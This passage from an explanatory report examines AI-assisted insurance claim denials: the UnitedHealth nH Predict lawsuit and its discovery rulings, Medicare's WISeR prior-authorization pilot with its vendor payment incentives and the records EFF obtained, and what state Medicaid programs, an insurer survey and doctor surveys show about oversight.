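| Decisions to end coverage | The staff involved in the cases of 300 patients; everyone who trained staff on the tool | The staff involved in all other cases |

Elkins allowed records from before UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict because a change in training, incentives or denials could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. The incentive records could confirm or refute STAT's report of a 1% target. Records from the company's AI Review Board could show whether its members raised concerns about the tool and, if so, what happened.

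Elkins denied the request for the source code and data because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. This makes sense for a case about who made the decisions, but it is a serious loss for anyone who wants to know whether nH Predict's forecasts are accurate or biased. The Arkansas coding error was found because the court case there examined how the software worked, and the patients in Minnesota may not be able to check for a similar error.

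The plaintiffs may still learn a lot without nH Predict's code. UnitedHealth agreed to produce templates of the tool's reports and data on how many notices it issued ending coverage, and it offered a sample of case records. If those records include the predicted discharge dates, an expert could compare them with the dates on which coverage ended.

### Delays and a new defense

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. The company then asked for more time, citing the volume of data and records "going back nearly nine years", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May it requested another extension. The patients did not oppose the request, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota approved it in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

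In the latest major dispute, the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because their plan promised review by clinicians and they got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a price that a company has filed with a regulator.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defense more than a year too late. They said they would otherwise have investigated what the company disclosed to government agencies and whether the agencies reviewed and approved it. They cited an earlier insurance case in the same court, in which the doctrine did not protect a practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. What UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict could therefore matter.

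Elkins sided with UnitedHealth on September 1. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) allows the new defense, gives the patients until October 14 to disclose their experts and directs both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its revised answer on September 4.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. The September ruling has probably pushed these dates back. Even on the May schedule, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

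Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar lawsuit, according to Potter.

### From one patient's case to a rate

Court records are good evidence of how a system worked and what its owner wanted from it. The UMR complaint describes a rule in enough detail for a programmer to rebuild it, and UnitedHealth's projections of savings may show what the company expected to gain from naviHealth. But patients who sue are not a random sample, and their lawyers have a strong incentive to lead with the worst cases, so Lokken's experience can't show how often the same thing happened to others.

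If UMR denied every drug screen automatically, then none of those patients got a review before the first denial. The rule doesn't show how many of them needed the test. The complaint refers only to "thousands" of affected patients across both kinds of claims.

nH Predict is harder because people made decisions along the way. The 300 patients covered by the March order could help if the parties choose them at random, which the order does not require. Suppose coverage ended within a day of the predicted date for 180 of them. That would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

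Even then, the match could mean that the physicians deferred to the software, that the forecasts were accurate, or that the software influenced when the reviews took place. Patients who had a setback after the forecast, such as an infection, would be a more revealing group. If their coverage still ended on the original date, accurate forecasting would be a poor explanation. Independent doctors would still have to read the files to find out how many patients lost care they needed.

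A settlement could prevent outside researchers from counting wrongful denials. When the Labor Department settled with UMR, it agreed that the confidential information the company had provided would stay under the court's protective order, so researchers can't use it.

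## Medicare's pilot and the experience of states, insurers and doctors

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, has long paid for most procedures without requiring approval in advance. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington in which private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for approval. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS wrote rules on explanations, clinician review and record-keeping, and a public-records lawsuit has already revealed much about how the companies followed them.

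WISeR covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections into the spine (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (Axios, 2025) also lists skin substitutes for wounds, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and arthroscopy for knee arthritis.

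Each state has one vendor. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* names the vendors as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter.

### CMS's rules for the vendors

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, last revised May 2026) says vendors should normally answer a request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. Before a vendor denies a request, its clinicians must review it and confirm that it fails Medicare's coverage criteria.

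A vendor can also deny a request for technical errors or insufficient documentation, and CMS does not make clear whether a clinician has to see those cases. The vendor can dismiss a request without considering medical need if it has an invalid Medicare number or duplicates an earlier request.

The denial letter goes to the doctor, with a copy to the patient. It must contain a "detailed explanation" and describe how to resubmit the request and how to ask for a peer-to-peer call. Vendors must also post their clinical criteria online and suggest suitable alternatives to a service they refuse. As written, these requirements improve on the letters the AMA complains about, which often offer no alternative.

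Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like. When they do, they can ask to speak to a reviewer with expertise in the patient's condition, and the vendor must decide within 24 hours of the call.

Appealing is much harder, because Medicare's usual appeal rights apply only after the doctor has provided the service, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. A clinic might take that risk for an injection, but few hospitals are likely to implant a brain stimulator without knowing who will pay. The number of appeals will therefore be an even poorer measure of wrongful denials in WISeR than in Medicare Advantage.

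Doctors may also skip prior authorization. Medicare then holds the bill while the vendor reviews it, and the doctor has 45 days to send the medical records. The vendor must send its "medical review log" to Medicare's regional claims contractor for retention and audit. The guide does not list what the log must contain, so it may not record what the software recommended. For prior authorization requests, under the guide, vendors only have to keep and share the documents that support a decision if there is an appeal.

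CMS has added two features since the launch. Since April, a vendor can approve part of a request and deny the rest. CMS also told vendors that, starting in July, they should exempt doctors with good records. A doctor qualifies by making at least ten requests in an assessment period of up to a year and having 90% of them approved.

### A quarter of the savings

A vendor earns money only when Medicare does not pay for a service. For each denial that stands, CMS calculates

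payment = typical cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The typical cost is what Medicare recently paid in that area for the service and the care billed with it. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's score.

If a procedure typically costs Medicare $4,000 and the discount is 10%, a vendor with a high quality score receives $900 for a denial, and a vendor with the worst possible score receives $810. Neither receives anything for an approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that this gives vendors a reason to deny care and that the penalty for poor quality is too small to counter it.

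CMS's main protection is that the vendor loses the whole $900 if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if the doctor wins an appeal. The vendor therefore earns nothing from a wrongful denial if the doctor persists, but it still gets paid if the doctor gives up. If a review costs $50, the vendor can expect to profit from it whenever the chance of a lasting denial is above 5.6% ($50 ÷ $900), so a vendor that followed its financial interest would automatically approve only requests with at least a 94.4% chance of avoiding one.

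Private insurers have a similar incentive, which is in one respect stronger because a Medicare Advantage insurer keeps the full cost of a service it refuses. But it can lose members or star-rating points if it denies too much. A WISeR vendor is the only one in its state, so patients and doctors there can't choose another.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the office also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect. Hanson adds that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, which avoids the incentive problem.

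### Missing letters and a portal that didn't open

EFF sued CMS in March for records about the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The second batch includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors. The table follows Hanson's account of these letters.

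| Vendor | What CMS complained about | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal, due on January 5 and then February 5, still did not work | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical, did not affect clinical review, and were fixed by February 28 |
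| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

Patients can't act on a decision they never receive, even if Zyter is right that its clinicians were reviewing cases properly. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some doctors in Arizona obtained authorization but were then denied payment because of a billing mismatch.

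About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This is the safest way for such software to fail, since nobody wrongly loses care. Patients in Ohio still faced delays, however. In March, one doctor's office there reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request.

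The released records only partly show how many requests vendors denied. Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Virtix's denial rate of more than 50% is high even compared with the 27.6% rate in 2022 for the few services that already needed authorization in traditional Medicare.

CMS chose WISeR's services because it thought many of them were wasteful, so a high denial rate could be justified. Resubmissions can also inflate the rate. If a vendor denies a request twice for a missing form and then approves it, a simple tally counts two denials and one approval, though the patient got the procedure. EFF does not say whether its figures count requests this way.

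CMS probably already has better numbers, because it has to work out which denials still stood after resubmission and appeal in order to pay the vendors. The deadline for resubmitting requests denied in the first quarter was July 28, so CMS could publish how many first-quarter denials stood, by vendor and service, at little extra cost.

### How patients fared

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma, had gotten a spinal injection for back pain every quarter for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City and learned he now needed approval. He got the injection about a month later, after a second round trip. Tahir reports that the clinic then wanted him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

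Other accounts are worse. One doctor in Ohio described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure for spinal fractures. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* cites a Seattle Times report on a patient in Washington who needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial. People with bad experiences are the most likely to fill in a feedback form or call a newspaper, so these accounts show that serious delays happened but not how common they were.

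An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association is somewhat more systematic. Hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. But hospitals lose revenue when Medicare refuses a procedure, the survey came out in a Democratic senator's report, and it covers the state where CMS had questioned the vendor's denials.

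The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in the medical journal JAMA in October. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports these changes in the number of procedures:

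| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz estimates that, relative to other states, the injections fell by about 15% and the other covered services by about 20%. The services in the last row did not change significantly, but they should have fallen sharply too if something else had reduced procedures in those six states. The counts include patients who don't have Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

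The study can't show whether the missing procedures were wasteful. The effect also weakened between the first quarter and the second, perhaps because doctors learned what documentation the vendors wanted, or because patients who couldn't get a procedure in March had it in May. A year or more of data would help distinguish care that patients never got from care that was delayed. Even then, the study couldn't isolate the AI's contribution, because it compares prior authorization with no prior authorization.

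### Which safeguards are visible

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The published records contain little that would let an outsider check that claim.

| Safeguard | What is visible | What outsiders can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a clinician | A rule requiring it, and CMS's assurance | Minutes per case, and how often clinicians overrule the software |
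| Reasons for a denial | A rule requiring detail, and letters that were late, blank or missing | Whether the other letters gave specific and accurate reasons |
| Audit trail | A log of each review of a bill, sent to Medicare's contractor | Whether it records the software's output and what the reviewer read |
| Resubmission | A right to unlimited attempts | How many denials it reverses |
| Monitoring of patterns | CMS's question about Virtix's denials | What CMS concluded about them |

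Federal oversight was the safeguard most clearly at work. CMS found the problems within weeks, demanded corrective plans and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. But the public learned the details only because EFF sued. EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias or invented facts. Its list of the released records includes status reports, complaints and contracts, some of them for an official evaluation, but no results from such tests and no evaluation findings.

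Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for data on the pilot in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026). In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. The pilot's future is uncertain because the stopgap law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. If the pilot survives, it could expand to other services. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, and delays of several weeks would do far more harm for these than for most of the services it covers now.

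### States that watch only the totals

State Medicaid programs were using automation before WISeR began, but they know less about their automated tools. The people MACPAC interviewed said states use these tools most for imaging, medical equipment, dental care and drugs, and never to deny a request on medical grounds. States don't measure the tools' performance separately, so they may notice a problem only if an overall figure changes, such as the percentage of requests denied.

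Such figures can stay the same while decisions get worse. Suppose a plan denies 10,000 of 100,000 requests a year, and 1,000 of those denials are wrong. It then introduces software that misreads faxes but approves more of the doubtful requests. If the plan still denies 10,000 requests, but 3,000 of the denials are now wrong, the rate the state sees is still 10%. Some states intend to report how quickly plans decide, and automation would probably improve that figure whether or not the decisions were right.

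Several states have set up boards to review proposed uses of AI in Medicaid. MACPAC warns that boards without a legal mandate may lack money and expertise, and that insurers and vendors can write the rules for their own internal boards. A board also won't know how a tool performs after approval unless someone reports back.

The interviews are good evidence of what states don't collect, because officials have little reason to invent a gap in their own oversight. They are weaker evidence that software never denies care, because the plans and vendors were describing their own products and MACPAC did not examine case files.

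Some plans and states told MACPAC that they were holding back from automation, partly because federal rules might later force them to rebuild their systems and partly because they feared bad publicity. This caution may protect patients from bad tools, but it also delays the quick approvals that good tools could provide. MACPAC's proposals for federal guidance and disclosure by plans could help with both problems.

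### What insurers told their regulators

Of the 93 private insurers that took part in the NAIC's 2025 survey, 84% (about 78) used AI somewhere in their business and 37% (about 34) used it for prior authorization.

The 37% doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey's 68% for approvals, because the higher figure covers a single line of business and includes companies that were only exploring the idea.

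Insurers were answering their regulators, so they had reason to avoid outright falsehoods and also to present themselves well. Their unflattering answers are therefore the most believable, such as the admission by nearly a third that they did not regularly test for bias. A "yes" to questions about testing or documentation is harder to interpret, because an insurer that documents its model's accuracy or tests it for bias may have found poor results.

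The survey is also old for such a fast-moving technology. More insurers probably use AI for prior authorization now than when they answered.

### What doctors can and can't see

In an American Medical Association survey described by AJMC, a managed care journal, a typical practice handled 39 prior authorization requests a week and spent nearly 13 hours on them, or about 20 minutes each. Nearly 90% of the doctors linked the work to burnout.

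When the AMA released the survey, its president at the time, Bruce Scott, said insurers were using automated systems "to create systematic batch denials with little or no human review." The allegations against Cigna and UMR fit that description. But a survey of doctors can't establish how common the practice is, because most insurers don't tell doctors when they have used AI. A doctor who sees more denials than last year may blame software when the cause is a new coverage rule or a new contractor.

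Ohio's experience with WISeR shows how easily this could happen. Much of the trouble there came from a portal that didn't work, at a company that had planned to approve every request. But doctors asked in March about AI and prior authorization would probably have expressed a lot of anger.

The AMA also has an interest in the answer, since its members lose time and income to prior authorization. Doctors who are angry about it may be more likely to complete a survey. Doctors' estimates of the hours they spend on it are still useful, because no insurer sees that work.

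Doctors could give better evidence about safeguards if surveys asked about their most recent denial instead of their opinion of AI. They can check whether the letter named a missing document, whether their office had already sent it, and whether the insurer's doctor had read the notes before the peer-to-peer call. With a random sample of a few hundred denials, researchers could estimate how often each failure occurs, whatever software the insurer used.
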